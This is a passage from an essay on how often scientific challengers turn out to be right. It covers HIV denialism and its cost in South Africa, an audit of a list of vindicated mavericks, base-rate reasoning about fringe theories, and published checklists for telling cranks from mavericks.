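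Haemophilia provided a better comparison, because many patients used the same products and only some batches carried the virus. In a study published in *Nature* in 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues followed all 6,278 men and boys known to have haemophilia in the United Kingdom, of whom 1,227 had caught HIV from their treatment. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in every 1,000 died each year between 1977 and 1984. Between 1985 and 1992, the rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for the uninfected but rose to 81 per 1,000 for the infected by the end of the period. In total, 403 infected patients died over those eight years, compared with the 60 deaths expected from the death rates of uninfected patients.

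Among the infected patients in the study, those with mild or moderate haemophilia died at about the same rate as those with the severe form, though they needed much less treatment. This answers a sensible objection Duesberg could raise, that infected patients had probably injected more of the clotting products, which would raise both their chance of getting a bad batch and their dose of foreign protein. AZT can't explain the epidemic either, since it came into general use in 1987, six years after doctors first described AIDS.

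In a rough equivalent of Marshall drinking the ulcer bacterium, three laboratory workers accidentally infected themselves with purified HIV. They had no other risk factors, their immune systems deteriorated, and one developed a form of pneumonia typical of AIDS.

Treatment improved from 1996, as doctors combined several drugs, including a new kind that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to mature. If HIV were harmless, blocking its enzymes would not help patients. Frank Palella and colleagues followed 1,255 Americans with advanced infection and found that deaths fell from 29.4 per 100 patients a year at the start of 1995 to 8.8 in the middle of 1997. Other care was improving over the same years, but randomised trials also found that the new drugs helped. In one trial of more than 1,100 patients, 6% of those who took a new drug with two older ones developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those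 who took only the older two.

An outsider in 1987 might reasonably have given Duesberg a small chance of being right. After the haemophilia study and the drug trials, there was no good reason to give him any appreciable chance, but he did not change his mind.

### South Africa

Nearly all AIDS researchers rejected Duesberg's claim, but Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, took it seriously. He doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and in 2000 he invited Duesberg and other dissenters to join an advisory panel. Mbeki's government argued that antiretroviral drugs were toxic. It restricted the use of nevirapine, which reduces the chance of a mother passing HIV to her baby, even though the manufacturer had offered it free. The country's highest court ordered the government to lift the restrictions in 2002, and a national treatment programme began only in 2004.

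Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the cost in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008). Their method was simple:

years of life lost = (people the state could have treated − people it did treat) × years gained per person

They assumed that South Africa could have treated 5% of the patients who needed the drugs in 2000, rising to 50% by 2005. It actually reached about 23% by 2005, when neighbouring Botswana had reached 85%. By that assumption, about 330,000 more people could have been treated over the six years. Each would have lived 6.7 years longer on average, a total of 2.2 million years of life. In a similar calculation for mothers and babies, they estimated that 35,000 infections in infants could have been avoided, saving another 1.6 million years of life.

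The answer depends heavily on what the government could have managed. The drugs were still very expensive in 2000, and a more willing president would also have faced shortages of clinics and staff. But the economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar figure using a different comparison. She used the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and started treatment early, to measure what was possible inside the country, and estimated about 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Duesberg objected that South Africa's population had kept growing through the supposed catastrophe. It had, but a population can grow while hundreds of thousands of people die early if enough babies are born.

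Neither figure measures the harm that Duesberg did personally. Mbeki made the decisions, and he had other reasons for distrusting Western drug companies.

### Scope or ease of testing

Atwood says that Marshall and Warren's claim wasn't a new paradigm, because doctors often suspect bacteria when a disease involves inflammation. Doctors may have accepted the claim within a decade because it required so little change in their thinking.

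The relapse trials explain the timing better than the narrowness of the claim does. The claim was as narrow in 1984 as in 1994, but specialists' opinions changed greatly between those years as the trial results came in. Each trial needed about a hundred patients, some cheap drugs and a year of follow-up, and any large hospital could repeat it. The result was also easy to interpret, since the ulcers either came back or didn't.

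A claim's scope is hard to separate from its ease of testing because narrow claims are often easier to test. Cold fusion was a sweeping claim, but many laboratories could test it cheaply, and most physicists made up their minds within months. Continental drift was also sweeping, but the decisive evidence lay under the ocean, and the dispute lasted half a century. The prion hypothesis was closer to a single claim, yet biologists still took about fifteen years to agree, partly because they had to wait for experimental animals to fall ill. In these few cases, the speed of agreement was more closely related to the difficulty of the test than to the scope of the claim.

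Scope may still have mattered, because the claim was broad for gastroenterologists even though it was narrow for medicine as a whole. It meant that the treatments they had spent their careers improving were not aimed at the main cause of ulcers. They accepted it more slowly than microbiologists, who simply found a new stomach bacterium interesting. But gastroenterologists also knew more about ulcers and had seen acid drugs work, so their resistance wasn't necessarily a matter of pride.

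A cheap test also needs someone who can run it and is interested in doing so. Lykoudis's trial would have cost about as much as the later ones, and it might have settled the question twenty years earlier. Marshall got his tests done because he could show people a bacterium under a microscope and give them a culture to grow.

Duesberg's claim was also testable, and the tests contradicted it. How easily a claim can be tested therefore helps predict how long a dispute will last, but is almost no help in predicting who will win. It still makes a large practical difference to outsiders, because someone who was unsure about ulcers in 1984 or AIDS in 1987 could suspend judgement and expect good evidence within about ten years. Patients who had to choose a treatment in the meantime, and governments facing an epidemic, could not wait that long.

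## How often challengers turn out to be right

Four of the seven challenges described so far turned out to be right, but that does not give the next challenger a four in seven chance. Historians write about disputes that changed a science or did a lot of damage. They remember a failure only if something about it was unusual, such as a press conference that made laboratories around the world rush to repeat an experiment, or the support of a head of government. An ordinary failure is a manuscript that a few journals rejected and its author gave up on, and it rarely gets counted because nobody writes its history.

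Famous successes also make ridicule look like a good sign. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a university physics blog, points out that even if experts sometimes ridicule a genius, the people they ridicule are not usually geniuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts ridicule 90% of all challengers, and that 10 challengers in every 1,000 are right. They will ridicule nine of the 10 who are right and 891 of the 990 who are wrong. A ridiculed challenger then has a one in 100 chance of being right, the same as any other challenger.

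The post also claims that lone geniuses almost never overturn orthodoxy after years of ridicule. The physicist who wrote it could think of only one modern example that might count, Wegener, and admitted to knowing essentially nothing about the history of continental drift. The claim may be true, but the post supports it only with what the physicist could remember.

Another web page, *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists*, lists beliefs that great scientists have held since 1900, that most of their contemporaries thought completely misguided, and that never caught on. It leaves out Newton's alchemy and Kepler's astrology because it is hard to know how strange they seemed at the time. The page is a useful counterweight to lists of vindicated mavericks, but its compiler picked the entries because they failed. Combining the two kinds of list would not give a rate either, since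 the result would depend on how long each compiler kept looking.

### An audit of ten mavericks

Bill Beaty compiled an online list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them and later had to admit they were right. When the list began to circulate widely, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander checked its first ten entries in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017). He gave each entry one point if its story held up and half a point if it was partly true.

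| Entry | The list's story | What Alexander found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius | He barely got his degree, because he claimed that electrolytes contain charged atoms | His examiners had doubts, but leading chemists were excited at once | 0 |
| Hannes Alfvén | Astronomers derided his work on plasma, or electrically charged gas, for decades | They ignored it for about 30 years, and it was mostly correct | 1 |
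| John Baird | British scientists called the television pioneer a swindler | No record of this; the demonstration amazed them | 0 |
| Robert Bakker | He alone thought dinosaurs were warm-blooded | His professor thought so too, and the idea was respectable within seven years | 0 |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | Their boss stopped their work on a transistor | Beaty admitted that he had got part of the story wrong | 0 |
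| J Harlen Bretz | Geologists scorned his claim that a gigantic flood shaped eastern Washington | Basically true | 1 |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | Arthur Eddington discredited his work on black holes | Eddington attacked it, but other leading physicists quietly supported him | ½ |
| Ernst Chladni | Scientists thought meteorites were a peasant superstition | True, but his own work won acceptance within about ten years | ½ |
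| Francis Crick and James Watson | Their superiors told them to drop their research on DNA | Nobody ridiculed them, as the list admits | 0 |
| Christian Doppler | Physicists bitterly opposed his theory for two decades | No sign of this; another researcher confirmed the effect within three years | 0 |

The marks add up to three out of ten. Alexander was measuring how often a vindicated scientist had really spent years as a scorned loner. Most of the ten instead faced doubts only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority. The total is not a success rate for challengers, because the list includes only people who turned out to be right.

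The score is also rough. Beaty conceded in the list itself that nobody had ridiculed Crick and Watson or the two transistor researchers. Without those entries, the score is three out of eight. One commenter under Alexander's post would have given Chandrasekhar nothing. Eddington was attacking Chandrasekhar's calculation of the maximum mass of a white dwarf, a burnt-out star, and other physicists later developed the theory of black holes. Another commenter pointed out that Alfvén was right about how plasma behaves but also championed a theory of the universe that later measurements contradict. The commenter suspected that astronomers had shunned him for that theory. If Chandrasekhar gets no points and Alfvén gets half a point, the total is two.

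Ten entries are too few to judge the whole list. They run alphabetically from roughly A to D, which is better than choosing them by hand. But even if they were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across the full list.

Alexander concludes that scientists usually recognise a good idea after a few years, perhaps ten on average and very rarely as many as 30. The ulcer bacterium fits this well, and prions fit it reasonably well. Continental drift does not, and the examples below show that it is not the only exception.

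### What the experts already believed

Counting successful challenges to expert opinion requires knowing what the experts believed, which is easy to misjudge. From about 2009 Alexander worried that many published findings would fail if other scientists repeated the experiments, and he thought he was nearly alone. Then a poll in *Nature* found that 90% of scientists thought there was a reproducibility crisis and 3% thought there was not. His school psychology textbook had also claimed that IQ tests were biased because they asked about things like golf scores. He recognised the claim as false and took it as a sign that scientists had no idea what was in the tests. He later found a survey in which 97% of expert psychologists agreed that the tests measure cognitive ability reasonably well.

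In cases like these, people can agree with the experts while believing they are defying them, and a careless count would include them as successful challengers. Alexander says he would have got the consensus completely wrong on three subjects if nobody had surveyed the experts. In most historical disputes nobody surveyed the scientists, so historians have to infer what scientists thought from the minority who published an opinion.

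Alexander now thinks there are very few cases in which more than 90% of scientists believe something that smarter people know to be false. He admits that this position is suspiciously hard to refute. If someone points to an old error, he can reply that scientists corrected it. If some experts are attacking a current belief, he can call that the start of a normal change of opinion. If no expert is attacking it, he can call anyone who does a crackpot, and if that person turns out to be right, he can say that scientists corrected the error again.

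He also points out that the consensus may keep matching his own judgment because scientists are reliable, or because he picks experts who agree with him or adjusts his views to match theirs. He looked at questions that happened to interest him and judged the answers himself. His experience is good evidence that amateurs often misjudge what experts believe, but much weaker evidence of how often the experts are wrong.

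### Young fields and political pressure

The age of a field may affect how often challengers turn out to be right. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* argues that complete reversals are rare and happen mainly in two situations, one of which is when a field is small and young and is only beginning to build instruments that can test its assumptions. Physicists had long believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. In 1887, when Britain's first specialised society for physicists was only 13 years old, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the aether with equipment that earlier scientists could not have built, and found nothing.

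An old assumption can also survive in a mature field if nobody has tested it. Physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process could also happen. In 1956 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee noticed that no one had checked this for the weak nuclear force, which causes radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team tested the assumption and found that it was false for that force. According to the magazine, this was arguably the last reversal of that size in particle physics. Most discoveries since then have added to what physicists already believed.

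As a field grows, it also comes to include people with minority views. S-matrix theory dominated particle physics in the 1950s and 1960s, but some physicists kept working on quantum field theory. When experiments favoured quantum field theory, the majority adopted a position that respected colleagues already held. It is hard to say who the challenger was or when the challenge began.

This suggests that challenges to untested assumptions belong in a different reference class from challenges to results that thousands of experiments depend on. The idea is sensible, but the article supports it with examples rather than a count of cases. One example is the claim that Minsky and Papert's book stopped perceptron research, but the decline had started several years earlier. Continental drift only partly fits the pattern. Geology had been a profession for generations when Wegener gave his lecture,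 but geologists had barely begun to explore the ocean floor.

The other situation is political. In 1989 the US National Cancer Institute and other medical organisations recommended that women start having mammograms at 40. Three years later a large Canadian trial found that screening women in their forties did not reduce deaths, and the institute's director eventually announced that it would stop promoting it. Experts at a 1997 conference concluded that the data did not support screening before 50. Congress then voted 98–0 to order the institute to support screening women in their forties, and it did. A tally of official reversals would include both policy changes, but the second was not a vindication, because the institute was responding to the vote and not to new evidence.

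Warnings about a danger can be just as hard to classify. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID was not airborne. Within days a group of aerosol researchers and ventilation engineers led by Lidia Morawska told the WHO that this was wrong. Its advisers rejected the group's evidence that August, but by the end of 2021 the WHO had accepted that the virus could spread through the air. Whether this counts as a successful challenge depends on who the relevant experts were. If they were specialists in infectious disease, Morawska's group were outsiders who overturned a consensus in under two years. But the group already held the standard view among people who study how particles move through air, so if those were the relevant experts, there was no consensus to overturn.

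### Arguing from the successes

Gradowski blames ridicule for the long neglect of continental drift. She argues for tolerating fringe theories in general, and cites many others that proved right. Between 1915 and 1993 mariners reported 235 sightings of glowing seas, which scientists routinely dismissed as hallucinations. In 2005 researchers found a glowing sea in old satellite images. Camillo Golgi described a structure inside cells that specialists dismissed for more than half a century as a flaw in his staining method, until electron microscopes showed that it was real. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of our cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

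Gradowski's most detailed case after drift is the magnetic sense of birds. Alexander von Middendorff suggested in 1859 that migrating birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. The biologist August Weismann called the idea absurd. By the 1960s, critics had better reasons to doubt it. Experimenters had tried for decades and failed to disrupt birds' navigation with magnets, for instance by attaching them to pigeons. Nobody knew how an animal could detect such a weak field. Biologists had discovered in the 1950s that birds steer by the sun and stars, so a magnetic sense seemed unnecessary.

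In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel put European robins inside electric coils that shifted the direction of magnetic north, and the birds changed direction to match. Even then other researchers were very sceptical. A convincing experiment had taken 107 years from the first suggestion, compared with Alexander's 30. The case also shows that a run of failed experiments is not always final, which gives supporters of cold fusion some encouragement. But the robins responded to an ordinary change in their surroundings that an experimenter could switch on and off, and cold fusion researchers still have no effect they can control in this way.

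Gradowski argues by induction. Scientists have ridiculed theories that later proved correct, and the ridicule delayed useful research. Some theories they ridicule today may also be correct, and ridiculing them is likely to cause more delay. But she chose her cases because they succeeded, so they show only that the success rate of ridiculed theories is above zero, and don't show whether it is one in ten or one in a million.

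She concedes that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, or at least have not succeeded yet, and she raises the objection that the successful share is minuscule. Her main reply is that failure means little when hardly anyone gives a theory a fair hearing. In the ulcer story, for example, we know John Lykoudis was right about infection only because Marshall and Warren later proved it with better evidence. If they hadn't, he would still look like one more doctor with a secret remedy, and there may be others like him whose ideas nobody has revived.

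This effect would have to be enormous to make a fringe theory likely to be right. Suppose that one fringe theory in 10,000 is accepted, and that scientists' hostility keeps out nine other correct theories for each one accepted. Then one fringe theory in 1,000 would be correct. At that acceptance rate, scientists would have to reject about 5,000 correct theories for every one they accept before a typical fringe theory was as likely to be right as wrong.

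Gradowski also replies that failure in science is provisional and that most mainstream theories fail too. This reply is less convincing, because theories fail in different ways. Newton's theory of gravity failed but engineers still use it, whereas a failed fringe theory often leaves nothing to use. And if a mainstream theory is wrong, it doesn't follow that a particular rival is right.

Her best reply is that scientists can tolerate a theory without believing it. They could stop mocking an idea while still giving it a one in 1,000 chance, and that would take them very little effort. But she also thinks scientists should treat working out the most charitable version of a fringe theory as part of their job. That takes time, so the number of such theories matters a good deal.

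Some of the successes she lists are also partial. She counts the discovery of organic dust in space as a vindication of the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe. Astronomers have found plenty of organic molecules there, but hardly anyone accepts the claim in the 1979 book she cites, *Diseases from Space*, that diseases come from space. Whether this counts as a success depends on which claim we treat as the core one, and we make that choice already knowing which claim did well.

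Critics of fringe science rely on chosen examples too. Gradowski quotes the geologist Steven Dutch, who wrote in 1982 that fringe science "hardly ever anticipates real scientific revolutions and often ends up opposing them". Dutch's examples were creationists and followers of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that the Earth had stopped turning in historical times. Both groups wrongly doubted plate tectonics, but two examples cannot establish how often fringe theories are wrong.

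### Lewis on contrarians

Gregory Lewis's case for following the experts depends largely on mavericks being wrong more often than right, because following the experts gives better results only when the maverick is wrong. Lewis says mavericks are more often wrong, but he offers no count. Few people would dispute the claim, and Gradowski accepts it for fringe theories. She and Lewis disagree about what to do with an idea that is probably wrong.

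Lewis also considers people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose occasional big wins pay for many losses. He thinks their bold guesses are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, and that they tend to take radical positions even where there is no good explanation of why the experts would be mistaken. This may well be accurate, but he does not name these people or list their predictions, so readers cannot check his estimate.

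In a footnote he credits the philosopher William MacAskill with a further reason for caution, which is that some successful contrarians are merely lucky. Invented numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose 1,000 people each defend three unpopular claims, every claim has a 10% chance of being right, and nobody has any special skill. The chance that a given person is right at least twice is

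(3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.028

About 28 people will therefore have been right against the experts at least twice. They will seem worth listening to, but each of their next claims will still have a 10% chance of being right.

Lewis argues that when a contrarian with a good record attacks a consensus, our confidence in the consensus should fall, though usually not below half. For instance, if someone's attacks on expert opinion have succeeded three times in ten, and luck does not explain it, we might lower our confidence in the view they are now attacking from 99% to 70%. A drop that large is a good reason to investigate, but the experts would still probably be right.

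His estimates of one in 100,000 for cold fusion and one in a million for extrasensory perception are judgments rather than counts. He bases the second partly on extrasensory perception researchers' bad record of prediction.

It is very hard to justify numbers this small by expert rejection alone. If scientists have firmly rejected 10,000 ideas and ten later proved right, the average rejected idea had a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Both figures are invented, but it is not hard to think of ten rejected ideas that proved right. For the average to be one in 100,000, scientists would need to have rejected a million ideas, with only those ten proving right. An estimate as low as Lewis's therefore needs further evidence about the particular claim. For cold fusion there is plenty, including the missing neutrons and the many failed attempts to reproduce the heat.

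### Which challenges to count

The success rate depends heavily on whether we include every letter that a crank has sent to a physics department. If we do, the number of rejected ideas could reach a million. The figures below are invented, and each row includes everyone in the rows above it.

| Challenges counted | Number | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by specialists in the field's main journals | 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
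| All published papers by trained scientists | 1,500 | 15 | 1 in 100 |
| The same, plus manuscripts that journals rejected | 18,000 | 18 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All submissions, including letters, emails and self-published books | 200,000 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 |

The rate falls by a factor of 1,000 from the top row to the bottom, even though every row describes the same world. Someone who says that one challenge in ten succeeds and someone who says one in 10,000 could both be right, because they may be counting different challengers. People may disagree about how seriously to take dissenters partly because a journal editor has in mind the submissions that arrive every day, while a historian has in mind figures like Wegener.

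Neither extreme is a good estimate for most individual challengers. The bottom row combines specialists with people who have never studied the subject. The fourth row adds 182,000 challenges to the third, but only two of those added are right, a rate of one in 91,000. A specialist who publishes in a main journal still has a one in ten chance of being right, however many letters other people send the editor.

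The table also shows that outsiders can be prominent among the successes even when an outsider's challenge is very unlikely to be right. Half of the 20 correct challenges came from outside the top row, but so did nearly all of the 199,980 incorrect ones. A historian who studied only the 20 successes might wrongly conclude that specialists have no special advantage. Collections of successes like Gradowski's can't correct this error because they leave out the failures.

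Her own definition makes the failures especially hard to find. She suggests measuring how fringe a theory is partly by how rarely it appears in the relevant academic journals, so a search of those journals will miss the most fringe theories. Published challenges may also appear outside those journals. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* (Campanario and Martin, 2004), an article about such challenges, appeared in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which Gradowski calls a repository for fringe science. A search limited to mainstream physics journals would not find this article or the other work published there.

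The success rate also depends on what counts as one challenge. Gradowski names Abraham Ortelius and 16 other authors who suggested some movement of the continents before or around the time of Wegener's lecture, so drift could count as one success or as more than a dozen. Cranks repeat each other too. If 50,000 of the letters describe the same perpetual-motion machine, they could count as 50,000 failures or as one. Counting ideas is better for estimating whether a new theory is true, though counting people is more useful to an editor deciding how to spend their time.

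At one hour each, that editor would need about 100 working years to read the 182,000 letters, emails and self-published books, and might not recognise the two correct ideas among them. So it is reasonable for scientists to leave most such submissions unread, although they will occasionally miss something important.

A better count would start before anyone knew how the disputes would end. Researchers could record every challenge submitted to a set of journals in one year, including the rejected ones, along with its core claim, and check the claims decades later. This would prevent anyone from choosing cases by their outcome or narrowing a claim to the part that survived. It would still miss ideas that people were afraid to submit, and a challenge like von Middendorff's would look like a failure for a century.

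Lewis mentions a faster alternative, suggested to him by Pablo Stafforini. A contrarian and a sceptic pay an expert to read the contrarian's case and bet the fee on whether the expert's opinion will change significantly. If many people did this and published the results, the losing arguments would be on record along with the winning ones. The bets would measure whether a case can persuade an expert rather than whether it is true, so Wegener might well have lost one in 1930. But they would give contrarians an early and fairly cheap way to find out whether experts would still reject their argument after reading it.

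## Signs proposed for telling cranks from mavericks

A base rate can't distinguish between dissenters in the same class, but markers might. People have been publishing lists of markers since the 1950s, and most of the lists aim to separate cranks from mavericks. A maverick goes against prevailing opinion but answers evidence and criticism, while a crank holds to a claim regardless of either. Because the words describe conduct, a maverick can be wrong and a crank can be right by luck, so a list that identified every crank could still be a poor guide to whose claim is true.

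### Where the lists came from

Martin Gardner listed signs of a crank in his 1952 book *In the Name of Science*. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) quotes the list. Gardner thought the most important sign was that cranks work in almost total isolation from their colleagues. The next was a tendency to paranoia, which he thought gave them the stamina to fight alone. According to Gardner, a crank considers himself a genius, thinks his colleagues are blockheads and believes they persecute him. He attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he has invented.

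Gardner's main sign of a crank, isolation from other scientists, doesn't fit one of his own cases. He gave Lysenko a chapter, but Lysenko was running Soviet biology in 1952.

The chemist Irving Langmuir, a 1932 Nobel laureate, was more interested in honest scientists who fool themselves. He described several in a 1953 talk, and a colleague's transcript appeared after his death as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968). In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported "N-rays", which supposedly made a faintly lit surface look brighter to someone in a dark room. The American physicist R. W. Wood visited him and, in the dark, pocketed the aluminium prism that was supposed to bend the rays, but Blondlot went on getting the same measurements.

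Langmuir had exposed a similar mistake. In 1929, Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes at Columbia University were counting flashes on a screen struck by alpha particles. They said the count changed sharply if they altered a voltage by a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir whispered to an assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. About half of Barnes's next twelve readings were right, as expected if he was guessing.

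Langmuir listed six symptoms of such research:

- The effect is about the same size however strong its cause is.
- It stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
- Its supporters claim great accuracy.
- They explain it with fantastic theories that contradict experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses thought up on the spur of the moment.
- Supporters grow to about half the number of critics and supporters combined, then gradually disappear.

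The first two matter because people at the limit of their senses can't be sure whether they are seeing something, and can easily find reasons to throw out readings that don't fit. Ten bricks gave off no more N-rays than one, which should have worried Blondlot. The last symptom is useless because nobody can see it until the dispute is over. The others were also easier to recognise afterwards. The historian Michael Gordin, in an extract on Big Think, notes that Blondlot was in good standing and that N-rays seemed plausible when he announced them. At one time about half the papers on N-rays supported him.

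Claims of great accuracy can also be true. A colleague thought Walter Pitman's magnetic stripes were too symmetrical to be real, but they were real.

The mathematical physicist John Baez compiled a humorous list, *The Crackpot Index*, after moderating an internet physics newsgroup for a long time. It starts each author at −5 points and adds points for bad signs. An author would score 120 if he said how long he had worked on his theory (10 points), stressed that he worked alone (10), put three words in capitals (15), compared himself to Galileo (40) and offered no testable predictions (50).

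In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep scientific nonsense away from juries, and some of them asked the physicist Robert Park how to recognise it. Park (2003), in *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science*, warned about discoverers who:

- take a claim straight to the media
- say a powerful establishment is suppressing it
- report an effect at the very limit of detection
- rely on anecdotes
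- argue that a belief is credible because it has lasted for centuries
- work in isolation
- need new laws of nature to explain what they saw

Park says a claim with several of these signs could still be legitimate. He illustrates the first sign with the Utah press conference on cold fusion, but adds that the scientist who cloned a sheep announced it just as publicly. The cloning announcement, however, came with enough detail for other scientists to judge it. So a lack of detail is probably a better warning sign than publicity.

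These lists come mostly from experience with people who were wrong. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) is instead based on fieldwork, in which Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. The average age in a database of dissident scientists was 65, and at least 11 of the 31 speakers at one meeting had backgrounds in engineering.

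Collins and his co-authors wanted to help officials work out which views belong to mainstream science, not to decide who was right. Individual brilliance is always in tension with the authority of the group in mainstream science, and they describe six ways of departing from it. Some people value their own brilliance and ignore the group ("pathological individualism"), and others mainly aim to oppose an accepted theory. Some pursue topics past their "sell-by date", which scientists once argued about but have lost interest in. Others set out to transform science itself, break its norms (as in research that tobacco companies paid for to create doubt), or address the public instead of scientists.

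Collins and colleagues think a scientist should be a reluctant revolutionary who tries to change as little as possible. Einstein and Max Planck overturned a great deal of physics while trying to preserve what they could. A scientist can therefore challenge a whole field without ever having wanted a revolution.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a different problem, in which a layperson hears two experts disagree and knows too little to judge the subject. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) compares this person to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

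Goldman's checks on experts amount to five questions, which the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends to policy makers. Can I make sense of the arguments? Which expert seems more credible? Which side do more experts agree with? Do the experts have relevant interests or biases? What are their track records?

Being outnumbered is a good reason to doubt dissenters in general, but it can't separate one dissenter from another, because nearly all of them are outnumbered. The other questions can, but they are harder to answer than they look. Duesberg's arguments about HIV made good sense in 1987 to a reader who didn't know about the patients who had caught AIDS from transfusions. There is no standard test of an expert's judgment about retroviruses. A track record comes closest, if the expert has made predictions that anyone can check. Price's lost bet on cold fusion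 is a fair reason to discount his later confidence in it.

The signs on these lists fall into four groups: the dissenter's conduct, the claim, how the evidence develops and how the field responds. Credentials and prizes come up so often that they need a separate discussion.

### The dissenter's conduct

Gardner, Baez and Park all count complaints of persecution against a dissenter, but some complaints are accurate. The physicist Brian Josephson, who shared the Nobel Prize in 1973, later came to believe in the paranormal. In *Coupled superconductors and beyond* (2012), he recalls that a supportive environment became hostile. His laboratory offered a student funding, then told the student it would not be available for a project under Josephson's direction. That treatment may have been unfair, but it isn't evidence that telepathy exists. Marshall, who was right about ulcers, also complained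 about his opponents.

The science writer Matt Ridley thinks that a heretic who is right collects favourable evidence just as eagerly as one who is wrong. If so, one-sidedness is little or no help in telling mavericks from cranks.

A more useful sign is whether dissenters let critics check their work, and what they do when their work fails the check. Scientists who look hard for their own mistakes often find them and withdraw their claims, as Paneth and Peters did with theirs about palladium and helium. So the claims such scientists still defend after a few years should be right more often than average.

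Openness alone does not distinguish mavericks from cranks. Davis and Barnes were delighted to show Langmuir their experiment. When Barnes failed the test, he immediately blamed gas in the tube, and Davis presented the results to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. But about a year and a half later, they reported in a published note that they could not reproduce the effect. By the definitions above, they behaved like cranks in 1929 and like mavericks in 1931, although their original claim was wrong.

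### The claim

A claim looks worse if nobody can explain how it could be true, or if it conflicts with established results. Park goes furthest, saying that a claim that requires new laws of nature is almost certainly wrong. Gradowski lists seven scientific norms, including consistency with established theories and a possible mechanism. She uses the list to measure how far a theory is from the mainstream, but doesn't assume that distant theories are false.

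This marker worked well for cold fusion, which contradicted physicists' successful theory of how nuclei fuse. It gave the wrong answer for Wegener, because the forces he proposed were far too weak, and for Prusiner, because nobody knew how a protein could multiply without genes. Excusing a missing mechanism and counting only conflicts with known facts would not have helped Wegener, because geophysicists in the 1920s thought they had positive evidence that continents could not plough through the Earth.

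Contradicting established results is still probably a somewhat useful sign of a crank, because those results are usually right and claims that contradict them are usually wrong. The cases of Wegener and Prusiner show only that such claims are sometimes right. If geophysicists had called 1,000 theories impossible and only continental drift had turned out to be correct, they would still have been right 999 times.

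### Whether the effect grows

A real effect usually gets clearer as researchers improve their instruments and learn what controls it. Park complains that thousands of papers report telepathy and similar powers, but that researchers have found no way to boost the signal.

Quantum computing, by contrast, produced stronger results over time. Aaronson, in *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis*, recalls how weak it looked at first. The physicist David Deutsch had one concrete example, a way for a quantum computer to tell whether exactly one of two switches was on with one query instead of two, but it worked only half the time. Other researchers made the method work every time, which still only doubled the speed. Then Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found a problem that a quantum computer could solve enormously faster. Dan Simon tried to prove that the advantage was an illusion and instead found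 strong evidence that it was real. Peter Shor built on Simon's work to show that a quantum computer could efficiently find the factors of large numbers, which would break a widely used code. An outsider could see this progress without following the mathematics, and could also see that even a sceptic's work had strengthened the case.

A single impressive test is a weaker sign than steady growth. In the late 1920s the Alabama physicist Fred Allison began to identify chemicals by watching for tiny changes in the brightness of a flickering light. Hundreds of papers followed, some announcing new elements. In Langmuir's account, the American Chemical Society had decided to stop publishing such papers but made one exception. Allison's colleagues had secretly labelled 20 or 30 solutions, and he had identified every one correctly. Langmuir could not explain this. But Wendell Latimer, a chemist who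 had used the method to report a rare form of hydrogen, could never get it to work again, and nothing came of the effect.

A lack of progress can also mislead. Astronomers needed almost three centuries to measure the shift in nearby stars that Copernicus's theory implied. The case for continental drift grew little between 1930 and the 1950s, when few geologists were working on it, and by 1950 the theory looked thoroughly outdated. A lack of progress should count heavily against a claim only when capable people have kept looking with better equipment, as they have for cold fusion.

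### Loud refutation and indifference

In the 2015 Slate Star Codex post *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Scott Alexander suggested paying attention to how loudly experts object. He observed that biologists write whole books against creationism, while experts reacted to the contrarians he respected with something close to boredom. One was Judith Rich Harris, who argued that parenting style has little effect on how children turn out. Alexander didn't agree with everything she said, but he noticed that developmental psychologists were not rushing to denounce her.

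He had seen something similar when he became interested in AI risk around 2007. People told him that no legitimate AI experts were worried, and he found this was mostly true. But the experts hadn't decided there was nothing to worry about. They worked on other things and had not considered the question. By contrast, every expert on vaccines and autism had concluded that vaccines don't cause autism.

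Alexander also gave a counterexample. Serious astronomers ignore Time Cube, a notorious website with a bizarre theory about the nature of a day, because its author is too obscure or too wrong to bother with. This is a bigger problem than Alexander suggests. Most cranks who write to scientists get no reply, so silence can't be much of a sign that someone isn't a crank.

The famous cases also break the rule in the other direction. Wegener, Prusiner and Marshall all met loud opposition, and they were right. Cold fusion and Duesberg's theory fit the rule, but many researchers tried to test cold fusion because it would have been important if true. Refuting a claim takes time, so experts do it mainly when the claim has attracted followers or could do harm. Loud opposition therefore shows how much attention a claim has received, not how likely it is to be true.

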